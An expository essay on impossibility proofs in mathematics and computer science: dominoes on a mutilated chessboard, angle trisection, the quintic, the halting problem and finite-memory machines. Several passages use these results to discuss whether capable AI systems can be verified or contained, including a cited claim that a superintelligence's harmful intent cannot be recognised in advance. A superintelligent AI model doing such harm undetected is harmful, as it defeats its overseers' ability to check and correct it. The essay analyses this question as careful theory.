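# Proofs of impossibility in computer science and mathematics: what they establish and what they do not

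## What a proof of impossibility states

A proof of impossibility is a mathematical argument that no method of a stated kind can do a stated thing. One of the oldest shows that no ratio of two whole numbers equals the square root of 2. In 1936 the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can answer certain precisely stated questions in every case. Computer scientists have since proved many more impossibility results. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted over a hundred in distributed computing alone, a field that studies separate processes that have to coordinate. More recently, writers on AI safety have used these theorems to ask whether anyone could verify or control a very capable system. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results that they think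 bear on AI, and mark several as unproved.

A proof of impossibility settles a question, which no number of failed attempts can do. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that if several nth powers add up to another nth power, there must be at least n of them, so that a fifth power needs at least five. The conjecture stood until 1966, when L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found an exception with four: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The earlier failures had shown only that an exception was hard to find. David Hilbert counted a proof of impossibility as a full settlement. In a 1900 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he held that every definite problem must admit either an answer or a proof that no solution exists.

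### Dominoes on a chessboard

A proof of impossibility has to deal with every possible attempt, including those that nobody has thought of. A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows how this can be done. Sawing two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers exactly two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area. The puzzle is whether they can cover the board without overlapping or sticking out over the edge.

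Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. A full board has 32 squares of each colour. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other, which no arrangement of 31 dominoes can cover.

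Every arrangement covers equal numbers of black and white squares, but the board has unequal numbers, so no arrangement can cover it. This proof does not require checking individual arrangements, so the same few lines work for a board of a thousand squares by a thousand, however many arrangements are possible.

Searching is much harder. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for automatic theorem provers because the colouring argument does not translate readily into their language. Results from a 2018 competition, which Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, support his conjecture. The entrants were SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true or else show that there is none. The competition included boards with sides of 15 to 20 squares, and no solver settled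 the two largest within the limit of 5,000 seconds. A solver that runs out of time establishes nothing about the board, and one that finishes proves the impossibility only for that size.

Unequal colour counts prove that no covering exists, but equal counts are not enough to prove that one does. For example, removing the two neighbours of a corner square, which are both of one colour, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere leaves 30 squares of each colour. A covering is still impossible because no domino can cover the isolated corner, so one argument for impossibility can fail where another succeeds.

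### Algorithms and Turing machines

The domino proof rules out arrangements of dominoes, but the theorems of Church and Turing rule out algorithms, so they needed an exact account of what an algorithm is. Logicians start from the idea of an effective method, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions; it yields the result in a finite number of steps; a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, at least in principle; and it demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long division qualifies, and so does checking a formula of simple "and/or/not" logic by writing out its truth table. The table becomes unmanageable after a few variables, but the method still qualifies because "in principle" ignores limits on time and paper.

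A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each input in a class, and each input is an instance of the problem. "Can dominoes cover this region of squares?" is a decision problem, and the sawn-off chessboard is one instance. This problem has a fast algorithm. A decision problem is undecidable if no algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance.

A proof that no algorithm exists for a problem needs a mathematical definition of "algorithm", and Turing supplied one. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. A fixed table determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move, which state to enter next, and when to stop. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of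 any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine. Almost every modern digital computer is a universal machine in its logical design.

A mathematician can strictly prove that no Turing machine solves some problem. Concluding that no algorithm solves it requires the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can. The thesis is not a theorem, because an "effective method" is informally one that requires no "insight", and "insight" has no exact definition. The case for the thesis is still very good. Church had proposed two definitions of computability that look nothing like Turing's, yet all three pick out the same functions. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", was persuaded once he saw Turing's. The logician Emil Post still objected to presenting the thesis as a definition. He thought it was a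 working hypothesis that needed "continual verification".

The thesis concerns what a person could work out by following rules. Whether a physical device could compute more is a separate question, and such devices remain hypothetical. The distinction makes no difference for software on ordinary computers, including today's AI systems.

### The parts of an impossibility theorem

What an impossibility theorem establishes depends on the permitted methods, the instances covered, the standard of success and the assumptions. Changing any one of them can make an impossible task quite easy.

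Lynch describes how researchers learned this while working on mutual exclusion, the problem of letting several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. By the mid-1970s computer scientists had published a series of algorithms for it without agreeing on an exact statement of the problem, and each paper seemed to solve a slightly different one. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard then tried to prove a minimum for the case where two processes communicate through a single memory cell, which either can read and rewrite in one indivisible step. They wanted to know how many different values the cell must be able to hold. Before they could prove anything, they had to define what counts as a correct solution and as an allowable implementation.

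The number of values the cell needs depends on how fair the scheme must be. Two are enough only if a process may wait for ever. For n processes, Lynch and her colleagues showed that the cell needs at least n + 1 values if there must be a limit on how many times others can go ahead of a waiting process. They suspected that it would still need about n values under the weaker requirement that no process waits for ever. They tried to prove this, and by studying why each attempt failed, they found an algorithm that needs only about n/2.

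The permitted methods matter just as much. If the processes can read a cell or write to it but cannot do both in one step, a single cell is not enough however many values it can hold, and n processes need n cells. Similarly, many SAT solvers rely on a rule of inference called resolution, and any resolution proof that dominoes cannot cover the sawn-off board grows exponentially with the size of the board. This growth is due to resolution, not to the problem itself. Using a stronger set of rules, Heule and colleagues produced a proof for a 50 by 50 board in about a second.

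Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable. This is the logic of "all" and "some", with relations such as "is less than". Leopold Löwenheim's work had shown in 1915 that an algorithm does exist for formulas that describe only properties of single things, without relations between them. A problem that no algorithm can solve for a whole class of instances may be solvable for a smaller class, and that smaller class may include every instance one cares about.

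In questions of safety, success is usually defined in terms of a checker, a procedure that takes a program or system and decides whether it has a stated property, such as being safe. A sound checker never passes an unsafe system, and a complete checker never rejects a safe one. Either is trivial to build alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. If safety is undecidable for some class of programs, no checker for that class always stops and is both sound and complete. A conservative checker is still possible. It is sound and rejects whatever it cannot settle, so its only errors are false alarms. It may be excellent or worthless, depending on how many safe programs it rejects, which the undecidability theorem does not determine. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that impossibilities of this logical kind rule out only guarantees of 100%, and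 they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough when they discuss a theorem about predicting intelligent systems.

Physicists are explicit about the assumptions behind their impossibility results, which they call no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as one showing that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be rejected. The proof alone does not settle which one. Dardashti observes in *No-Go Theorems* (2021) that such theorems have nonetheless stopped whole research programmes, although philosophers have paid little attention to what they can show in general. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems in their survey are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

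Engineers tend to respond to an impossibility proof by changing the problem. Lynch remarks that most developers who learn that their aim is provably impossible will keep trying, because they have some flexibility in their goals. They may settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". The theorem is still useful to them, since it may force them to state more clearly what their system achieves.

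### The order of "for every" and "there exists"

Much confusion about these theorems comes from putting "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Removing one black square and one white square from a chessboard can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 different boards. The mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that for every such board there exists an arrangement of 31 dominoes that covers it. Swapping the phrases gives the false claim that there exists an arrangement that covers every such board. Any arrangement of 31 dominoes leaves two particular squares bare, so it fits only one board.

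The same swap is easier to miss with checkers. For every program there exists a checker that is right about it, because either a checker that always returns "safe" or one that always returns "unsafe" will be right, even if nobody knows which. An undecidability theorem denies that there exists a checker that is right about every program. Equivalently, for every checker there exists a program on which it fails. That program may differ from checker to checker. No single program makes every checker fail, since one of the two checkers above is always right about it.

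### Checkers, single systems and goals

Arguments about safety often slide between three claims that sound alike:

- The claim about checkers: no checker correctly sorts all programs in some class into safe and unsafe.
- The claim about one system: this particular program is not safe, or nobody can prove that it is.
- The claim about the goal: no program with a given ability is safe.

Suppose, as a toy definition, that a program takes whole numbers as input, may output a number, and is unsafe if it outputs 13 on at least one input. No single checker can correctly decide, for every such program, whether it is unsafe. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

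The claim about one system can be illustrated with a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and outputs 13 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently prove that this program is safe. This shows only that attempts so far have failed, as they did for a long time with Euler's conjecture. To show that a proof is impossible, one would have to name a set of axioms and demonstrate that no proof from those axioms exists. Even then, a stronger set might yield one.

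Whether a program can be safe depends on what it must be able to do. No program that correctly adds any two numbers is safe, because it must output 13 when given 6 and 7. A program that only doubles whole numbers is safe, because its outputs are all even. Under the same definition of safety, no checker can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. The impossibility of such a checker therefore does not by itself show that a safe program with a given ability cannot exist.

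Suppose someone proves the claim about checkers for exactly the programs with some useful ability, so that no algorithm sorts those programs into safe and unsafe. Then infinitely many of those programs must be safe. If none were, a checker that always returned "unsafe" would be right about all of them. If only finitely many were, a checker could list them and return "unsafe" for the rest. Either checker would contradict the proof. For that class of programs, the claim about checkers therefore contradicts the claim about the goal. The argument does not show how to find or recognise any of the safe programs.

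How much the claim about checkers matters in practice depends on who is checking. It applies directly to an inspector who must rule on every program submitted and may make no mistakes of either kind. A builder can choose which program to write, and needs only one that has the ability and comes with a proof. A theorem's name can obscure whether it is about checkers or about the goal. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a result called "uncontainability", which is a claim about checkers, although its name suggests one about the goal. According to their summary, people cannot prevent a superintelligence from doing harm "by recognizing the intent ahead of time", because harmfulness is undecidable for complex programs.

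## Impossible with the permitted tools: the angle and the quintic

Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and a compass. Algebraists in the sixteenth century found formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree, and later algebraists looked for a formula for the fifth. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that neither exists. The theorem about angles shows that a specific angle, 60 degrees, cannot be trisected with these tools, while the theorem about equations, as Niels Henrik Abel stated it in 1824, rules out only a formula that works for all equations of the fifth degree.

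### What a straightedge and compass can do

The straightedge has no marks and can only be used to draw the line through two points the geometer already has. The compass can only be used to draw a circle with a given centre and radius. New points arise where these lines and circles cross, and the construction must end after finitely many steps. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, remarks that amateurs who try to trisect the angle usually miss the importance of these rules. They think mathematicians claim that the problem has no solution at all, when the theorem excludes only one type of method. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences decided to stop reviewing solutions to this and two other ancient construction problems.

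A proof has to cover every possible sequence of lines and circles, and algebra makes this manageable. If we fix a unit of length and give every point two coordinates, finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Finding where a circle meets a line or another circle means solving a quadratic equation, which may also require a square root. So every length a construction produces, however many steps it takes, can be computed from the number 1 using these four operations and square roots.

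The converse also holds. Norton shows in *Paradoxes of Impossibility* how to carry out each of the five operations with the two tools. To find √a, for example, one joins segments of lengths a and 1 end to end in a straight line and draws a circle with the combined segment as its diameter. A perpendicular from the point where the two segments meet reaches the circle at a height of √a.

The constructible lengths therefore lie in layers, with the ordinary fractions at the bottom. If D is a fraction whose square root is not a fraction, the numbers a + b√D, with a and b fractions, form a new layer, and arithmetic on these numbers gives only numbers of the same form. The square root of a number in this layer may require another layer above it. Every constructible length appears after finitely many layers.

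### Why 60 degrees is out of reach

A 60-degree angle is easy to draw, since it is the corner of an equilateral triangle. Trisecting it means drawing an angle of 20 degrees, which amounts to constructing a length equal to the cosine of 20 degrees, about 0.94. For any angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. The cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so x = cos 20° satisfies 4x³ − 3x = 1/2, or

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

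Setting y = 2x turns this into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, and a construction that reached x would also reach y.

No fraction solves the equation in y. Its coefficients are whole numbers and the first is 1, so any fraction that solves it must be a whole number that divides the final 1. The only candidates are 1 and −1, and they give −3 and 1 instead of 0.

Suppose some root of the equation can be constructed using square roots, and take a root that needs the fewest layers. It has the form a + b√D, where a, b and D lie in the layer below and b is not 0. Substituting it into y³ − 3y − 1 gives an expression P + Q√D, with P and Q also in the layer below. Since this expression equals 0, P and Q must both be 0, because otherwise √D would already belong to the lower layer. Then P − Q√D is also 0, so a − b√D is a second root. The equation has no y² term, so its three roots add up to 0 and the third root must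 be −2a. But −2a lies in the lower layer, so it needs fewer layers than the root we chose, which is a contradiction. Therefore no root is constructible, and straightedge and compass cannot trisect 60 degrees.

*Theorem of Wantzel* (Mainik, 2026) applies the same pairing of roots to any polynomial of odd degree with integer coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and no integer root. The constructible roots of such a polynomial come in pairs, so at least one of its real roots cannot be constructed.

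Pierre Wantzel published the first proof in 1837, while he was an engineering student in Paris. His main theorem concerns irreducible polynomials, those that do not factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients. If a constructible length is a root of such a polynomial, the polynomial's degree must be a power of 2. The cubic for 20 degrees has degree 3, so its roots are not constructible. *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) describes a gap in his argument. Wantzel showed that any polynomial sharing one root with his final polynomial shares all of them, and concluded that his polynomial was irreducible, but it could also have been a power of an irreducible polynomial. Julius Petersen supplied the missing step in the 1870s.

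René Descartes had offered a much weaker argument in 1637. He reasoned that trisection requires two new points on an arc, and that the curvature of a circle is so simple that a circle can fix only one point between two extremes. As *Can the quadratrix truly square the circle?* (2024) notes, he did not fully appreciate that each circle can build on points from earlier ones. Such repeated steps allow straightedge and compass to construct a regular 17-sided polygon, as Carl Friedrich Gauss found in 1796. The polygon's corners lead to an irreducible equation of degree 16, but a chain of four quadratic equations solves the problem.

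### Other angles and other tools

A right angle can be trisected. Its cosine is 0, so the equation becomes 4x³ − 3x = 0, which factors into x(4x² − 3) = 0. One root is √3/2, the cosine of 30 degrees, and constructing it takes only one square root. Norton halves the vertical radius of a circle and draws a horizontal line through the midpoint. The radius to the point where this line meets the circle makes a 30-degree angle with the horizontal.

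Many other angles are just as easy to trisect. Repeatedly halving 90 degrees gives 45 degrees, 22.5 degrees and so on, and halving 30 degrees the same number of times gives a third of each. Whole-number multiples of these angles can also be trisected, and some are arbitrarily close to 60 degrees. For example, a geometer can exactly trisect 171/256 of a right angle, which is about 60.12 degrees.

The theorem also applies only to exact trisection. Norton notes that 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, and that each term can be constructed by repeated halving. For a 60-degree angle, the first five terms give about 19.98 degrees, and every further term cuts the error to a quarter. Finitely many steps can therefore come as close to 20 degrees as desired, but can't reach it exactly.

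Two marks on the straightedge remove the obstacle altogether. The following method goes back to Archimedes, according to tradition:

1. Draw a circle around the corner O of the angle, meeting its two sides at A and B, and extend the line AO beyond O.
2. Mark two points on the straightedge, one radius apart.
3. Keep the edge on B and slide it until one mark lies on the extended line, at D, and the other on the circle, at C, between D and B.

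The angle at D is exactly a third of the angle AOB. CD and CO are both one radius long, so triangle DCO has equal angles at D and O. Call each α. An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so angle OCB is 2α. OC and OB are also equal, so angle OBC is 2α too. AOB is an exterior angle of triangle ODB, so it equals α + 2α = 3α. If the angle is obtuse, one can first subtract a right angle, whose third can already be constructed.

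Euclid's rules forbid sliding the edge until the marks fit, although this is easy to do with a real ruler. Pappus, writing in the fourth century, knew that curves such as parabolas and hyperbolas could also be used to trisect any angle. He held that straightedge and compass were not enough, but did not suggest that this needed a proof.

No straightedge-and-compass construction can trisect a 60-degree angle, whereas for any single program, some checker gives the right answer, even if only by giving the same answer every time. That approach fails for the angle because the fixed answer would have to be an angle of 20 degrees, which cannot be drawn with those tools.

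### A formula for every equation of the fifth degree

Wantzel drew on methods that mathematicians had developed for another impossibility proof, about the quintic, an equation whose highest power is x⁵, as Lützen (2019) explains in *The history of mathematical impossibility*. The quadratic formula uses the coefficients, the four operations of arithmetic and a square root. The formulas for third- and fourth-degree equations are longer and also need cube roots. A solution built from the coefficients using arithmetic and roots of any whole-number order is called a solution in radicals.

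Joseph-Louis Lagrange examined the known formulas in 1770–71, hoping to extend them to the fifth degree. He admitted that the quintic might have no such formula, but he did not propose proving it. Paolo Ruffini published an incomplete proof of impossibility in 1799, which Lagrange ignored. Abel gave a proof in 1824.

Lützen argues that for most mathematicians of the time, solving a problem meant constructing its solution, so a proof that no solution existed seemed more a comment on mathematics than a result within it. Gauss stated in 1801 that he could prove which regular polygons are not constructible. The nine-sided polygon is among them, and trisecting a 120-degree angle would let one construct it, so his claim implied that trisection is impossible in general. He omitted the proof, citing lack of space. Abel proposed that mathematicians first ask whether a solution in radicals exists,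 and look for one only if it does. A proof of impossibility then answers the question as fully as a formula would.

Abel's theorem shows that no single expression in the coefficients, built from arithmetic and radicals, gives the roots of every quintic. It leaves open whether each quintic has its own expression of this kind, just as each of Gomory's chessboards has a covering although no single covering fits them all.

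Some equations of the fifth degree can be solved in radicals. One root of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2, and the other four are that number multiplied by the complex fifth roots of 1, which also have expressions in radicals. The publisher's description of Pesic's *Abel's Proof* (2004) credits Abel with proving that "algebraic equations of the fifth order are not solvable in radicals", which is false if it means every such equation.

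### Galois's test for a single equation

Around 1830 Évariste Galois found a way to decide whether a particular equation can be solved by radicals. He considered the rearrangements of an equation's roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. These rearrangements form the equation's group. Five roots have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rearrangements, but the group may contain far fewer.

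The roots of x⁵ − 2 = 0 are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, and each root has the same ratio to the one before it. A rearrangement that preserves this pattern is determined by where it sends two neighbouring roots. The first can go to any of the five roots and the second to any of the remaining four, so the group has 20 members. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, the group contains all 120 rearrangements. Factoring the polynomial modulo 2 and modulo 5 shows that the group contains a swap of two roots and a cycle through all five, and combinations of these produce every rearrangement.

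Galois's criterion is that an equation is solvable in radicals exactly when its group breaks down into stages of prime size. Each stage corresponds roughly to extracting one root of that order. The group of x⁵ − 2 breaks down into stages of sizes 5, 2 and 2, so the equation is solvable in radicals. The group of x⁵ − x − 1 has a stage of size 2, but the remaining part has 60 members and cannot be broken down further, even though 60 is not prime. The equation therefore has no solution in radicals. In *Digging deep to the roots of the power*, Aitchison attributes the difference between the fifth degree and the lower ones to this obstruction, since the full groups for three and four roots do break down into prime stages.

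The roots of x⁵ − x − 1 are easy to compute. The expression equals −1 at x = 1 and 29 at x = 2, so it crosses 0 between them. Checking its sign at the midpoint shows which half contains the root, and twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth, near 1.167304. Derbyshire (2006) observes in *Unknown Quantity* that anyone who needed a numerical solution to a quintic could easily find one. Exact formulas also exist if one permits more than radicals. In 1858 Charles Hermite, Leopold Kronecker and Francesco Brioschi independently solved the general quintic with elliptic functions, which add to the permitted tools much as marks on the ruler do for trisecting angles.

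Galois's result for x⁵ − x − 1 implies that no general formula exists, since a formula for all quintics would have to work for this one. The converse does not hold, because each quintic could have its own solution in radicals even if no single formula covered them all. Settling individual cases took a further theorem. Galois's theorem also gives an algorithm, since a computer can in principle work out the Galois group of any polynomial with rational coefficients and apply the test. Whether such an equation is solvable in radicals is therefore decidable, even though the answer is sometimes no. Turing found a question about programs that no algorithm can decide.

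## The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Some programs stop, while others run forever, by design or by mistake. No algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input. The proof takes a few lines and works for any ordinary programming language.

### A program that contradicts its checker

A program is a piece of text, so it can be the input to another program or even to itself. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own source code. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, halts(p, x), which returns "true" if program p stops on input x and "false" if it runs for ever. Anyone could then use it to write this program:

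```
flip(p):
    if halts(p, p) is true:
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

Given a program p, flip calls halts(p, p) to check whether p stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When flip runs on itself, it calls halts(flip, flip). If the result is "true", flip loops forever, so the result should have been "false". If the result is "false", flip stops at once, so the result should have been "true". Either way halts is wrong about flip, so no perfect checker exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe this as one of the most common modern versions of the proof.

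The table below shows why mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Each row is a program, each column is the text of a program used as input, and the entries are only examples.

| Program | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stops | runs on | stops | stops |
| B | runs on | runs on | stops | runs on |
| C | stops | stops | stops | runs on |
| D | runs on | stops | runs on | runs on |
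| flip | runs on | stops | runs on | stops |

The bottom row reverses the entries on the diagonal from A's result on A to D's result on D. It differs from A's row in the first column, from B's row in the second, and so on. A complete table would have a row for every possible program, and the reversed diagonal would differ from every row. But if halts were a program, flip would be one too, and its row would have to be in the table. Georg Cantor introduced this method in 1891 to show that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of two symbols.

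### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that `halts` always returns an answer, that the answer is always correct, that `halts` accepts every program as input, and that `flip` can call it. Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction.

Suppose the checker is never wrong but sometimes fails to answer. Then flip, run on itself, waits forever for an answer, and the checker has made no mistake. Anyone who knows that the checker is never wrong can work out that flip runs forever and add this answer to the checker as a special case. The improved checker still fails on a new version of flip that calls the improved checker.

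If the checker is allowed to make mistakes, it can return "true" for every program, but such a checker is of little use. Restricting the programs can be more useful. If a language requires the number of repetitions of every loop to be fixed before the loop starts, every program stops, so "true" is always correct. That language has no way to loop forever, so nobody can write flip in it.

The assumption that flip can run the checker caused an argument in 1965. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a three-line version of the proof in *The Computer Journal* and concluded that the function giving the right answer for every program "cannot exist". According to a blog post by egdaylight, a reader named H. G. ApSimon replied that every program either stops or does not, so the function exists by definition, even if some of its values are unknown. Strachey had also assumed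 that his routine was a program, and the contradiction showed only that one of his assumptions was false. In modern terms, the function exists but no program computes it.

Keeping the checker's code secret would not exempt it from the proof. If the checker is an algorithm, a program containing a copy of it exists mathematically, even if no one ever writes it down. The proof would not apply to a hypothetical device that did something no program could do, since flip could not include it. But programs that could call the device would have their own halting problem, and by the same argument the device could not solve it.

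### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, studied machines that print the binary digits of a number such as π, one after another. A machine that does this properly never stops, and the paper does not discuss the halting problem. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. His first undecidability theorem was that no machine can determine, for every machine, which kind it is.

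Every machine has a number that encodes its table of instructions. Suppose some test identifies the circle-free machines. Turing used this supposed test to describe a machine H, which goes through the whole numbers in order and tests each one. When H finds the number of the first circle-free machine, it prints the first digit of that machine's output. For the second such machine it prints the second digit, and so on. Each test finishes, and so does each calculation of a digit, so H keeps printing digits for ever, which makes it circle-free.

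H eventually reaches its own number. If H is the 50th circle-free machine on the list, it must work out its own 50th digit. The instruction for finding that digit is to work out H's 50th digit, so H loops forever and never prints it. H is therefore circular, which contradicts the previous paragraph, so the test cannot exist. Turing knew that reversing the digits on the diagonal would give a shorter proof, but he feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

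Turing then proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. Suppose such a checker existed. For any machine M, one can build a version that replaces its first 0 with another symbol, a version that replaces its first two, and so on. A new machine applies the checker to M and to each version in turn, and prints a 0 only when it finds one that never prints 0. The new machine therefore prints a 0 if and only if M prints finitely many. Applying the checker to the new machine shows whether M prints infinitely many 0s, and the same method works for 1s. Together the two answers show whether M is circle-free, which Turing had already proved undecidable.

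The printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem. Changing a program so that it stops exactly when it would print a given symbol turns a printing question into a halting question. Making a program print a special symbol just before it stops does the reverse. Turing used the printing problem to prove that provability in first-order logic is undecidable, which answered the *Entscheidungsproblem* of his paper's title.

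Whether a machine is circle-free is a strictly harder question than whether it halts. A machine halts if there is a step at which it stops, but it is circle-free if, for every number n, there is a step by which it has printed n digits. Hamkins and Nenu point out that even with unlimited correct answers about halting, we could not decide circle-freeness in general. It is easier to show that a harder problem has no algorithm, so Turing's first theorem is weaker than the undecidability of halting.

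The halting problem took its present form in the 1950s. Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* stated that no algorithm decides whether any given machine "eventually stops", and Martin Davis used the name "halting problem" in *Computability and Unsolvability* in 1958. For *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) searched the journals of the period and found no earlier use, but the first printed use he found was in a 1957 book by Hartley Rogers, who had seen Davis's manuscript and credited the result to Turing. Christopher Strachey recalled that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details.

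Lucas concludes that the halting problem is not among the contributions of Turing's paper. Hamkins and Nenu agree that the paper never states the problem, but consider it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" it undecidable. Their view seems better, because the undecidability of the halting problem follows easily from Turing's result about printing.

### Confirming that a program stops

The halting problem is semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no". The algorithm runs the program and answers "yes" if it stops. A program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one, so waiting alone can never establish that the answer is "no".

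An algorithm can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. No algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs for ever. If one could, running the two algorithms in alternating steps would eventually show whether any given program halts, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

Some programs that never stop are easy to detect. If a program returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat the same steps for ever. One way to detect this is to run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their states. If the program is in a repeating loop, the copies will eventually match. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the difficulty lies in programs that neither stop nor repeat a state. A program that counts upwards for ever is an example, because its number keeps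 growing. It is easy to see that this program never stops, but no method recognises every program of this kind.

This asymmetry also appears in the toy example, where a program is unsafe if it outputs 13. Running an unsafe program on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually confirm that it is unsafe, but no amount of running confirms that a program is safe.

### A program that contains an open problem

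Here is the earlier program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, changed so that it stops when it finds one instead of outputting 13:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test each such number n in turn and halt if it finds a counterexample. Each test is finite, because the program only has to try the primes below n. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so the program runs at least that far. It eventually halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect halting checker would settle the conjecture without anyone having to understand prime numbers.

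*On Turing machines* (Paulson, 2022) makes the same point with Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A program can search through all the possibilities and stop if it finds a solution. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to answer this one halting question, but since Andrew Wiles completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, they have known that the program never stops.

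A checker could even settle some questions that no single search can. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A search for the next pair stops if it finds one, but no finite number of successes proves that there will always be another. Turing's method for the printing problem can be applied here. A program goes through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, using halts to find out whether a search for twin primes above k would stop. If the answer is ever "false", the program stops. The program therefore stops exactly when there are only finitely many twin primes, so applying halts to it would settle the question.

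These examples make it hard to believe in a perfect checker, but they do not prove that none exists. Paulson notes that undecidability still has to be "rigorously expressed and proved". Undecidability also does not explain why Goldbach's conjecture is hard, because the conjecture is about a single program and undecidability only rules out a method that works for all programs.

### Finite lists and single programs

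A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. For any finite list of halting questions, some program prints the correct answers. For example, ten programs, each with a fixed input, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables of "stops" and "runs on", and one of them is right. A program that prints that table exists, even if nobody can tell which of the 1,024 it is. The same is true of all programs up to a thousand characters long that take no input, since there are only finitely many.

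Knowing how many of the programs stop would be enough to fill in the table. Suppose someone knew that exactly 612 out of 1,000 do. They could run all 1,000 side by side until 612 had stopped, and the rest would have to run forever. So a number between 0 and 1,000 contains all the missing information, but no algorithm can compute that number for every list of programs.

Even for a single program, the theorem can rule out a checker that works on every input, though not one that only has to work on finitely many. An example is a universal program U, which reads the text of a program p together with an input x and imitates p running on x. U stops on this combined input exactly when p stops on x, so a checker that worked for U on every input would solve the halting problem for all programs.

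Universal programs are common, and the Python interpreter is one. With unlimited memory, its halting problem would be undecidable. Davis's 1958 definition gave each machine its own halting problem, with the machine's starting situation as the input, and he proved that some machine has an undecidable one. Other machines have easy halting problems. For example, a program that doubles whatever number it receives stops on every input. Someone who relies on having just one program must therefore also show that it cannot imitate arbitrary programs, or that only certain inputs will reach it.

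### Machines with finite memory

Turing machines have an unlimited tape, but real computers have limited memory. If a machine's entire state, including its memory and its current place in the program, fits into n bits, the machine has at most 2ⁿ states. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice. Provided that it receives nothing from outside and each state completely determines the next, it will repeat the steps between those two visits for ever. Programs that neither stop nor repeat, which make the halting problem hard for Turing machines, therefore cannot occur on such a machine.

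A checker can therefore determine whether the machine stops by running it for 2ⁿ steps. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because the checker needs more memory than the machine it checks. It needs n bits to imitate the machine and about n more to count the steps. A version of flip that contains this checker does not fit into n bits, so the checker does not have to give a correct answer for it.

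This check is impractical because it takes too many steps. On a computer that carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the rate at which the fastest supercomputers do arithmetic, checking a 60-bit machine takes about a second. An 85-bit machine takes over a year, and every further bit doubles the time. For n = 300 the limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Yet 300 bits is less than 38 bytes, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 10¹¹ bits.

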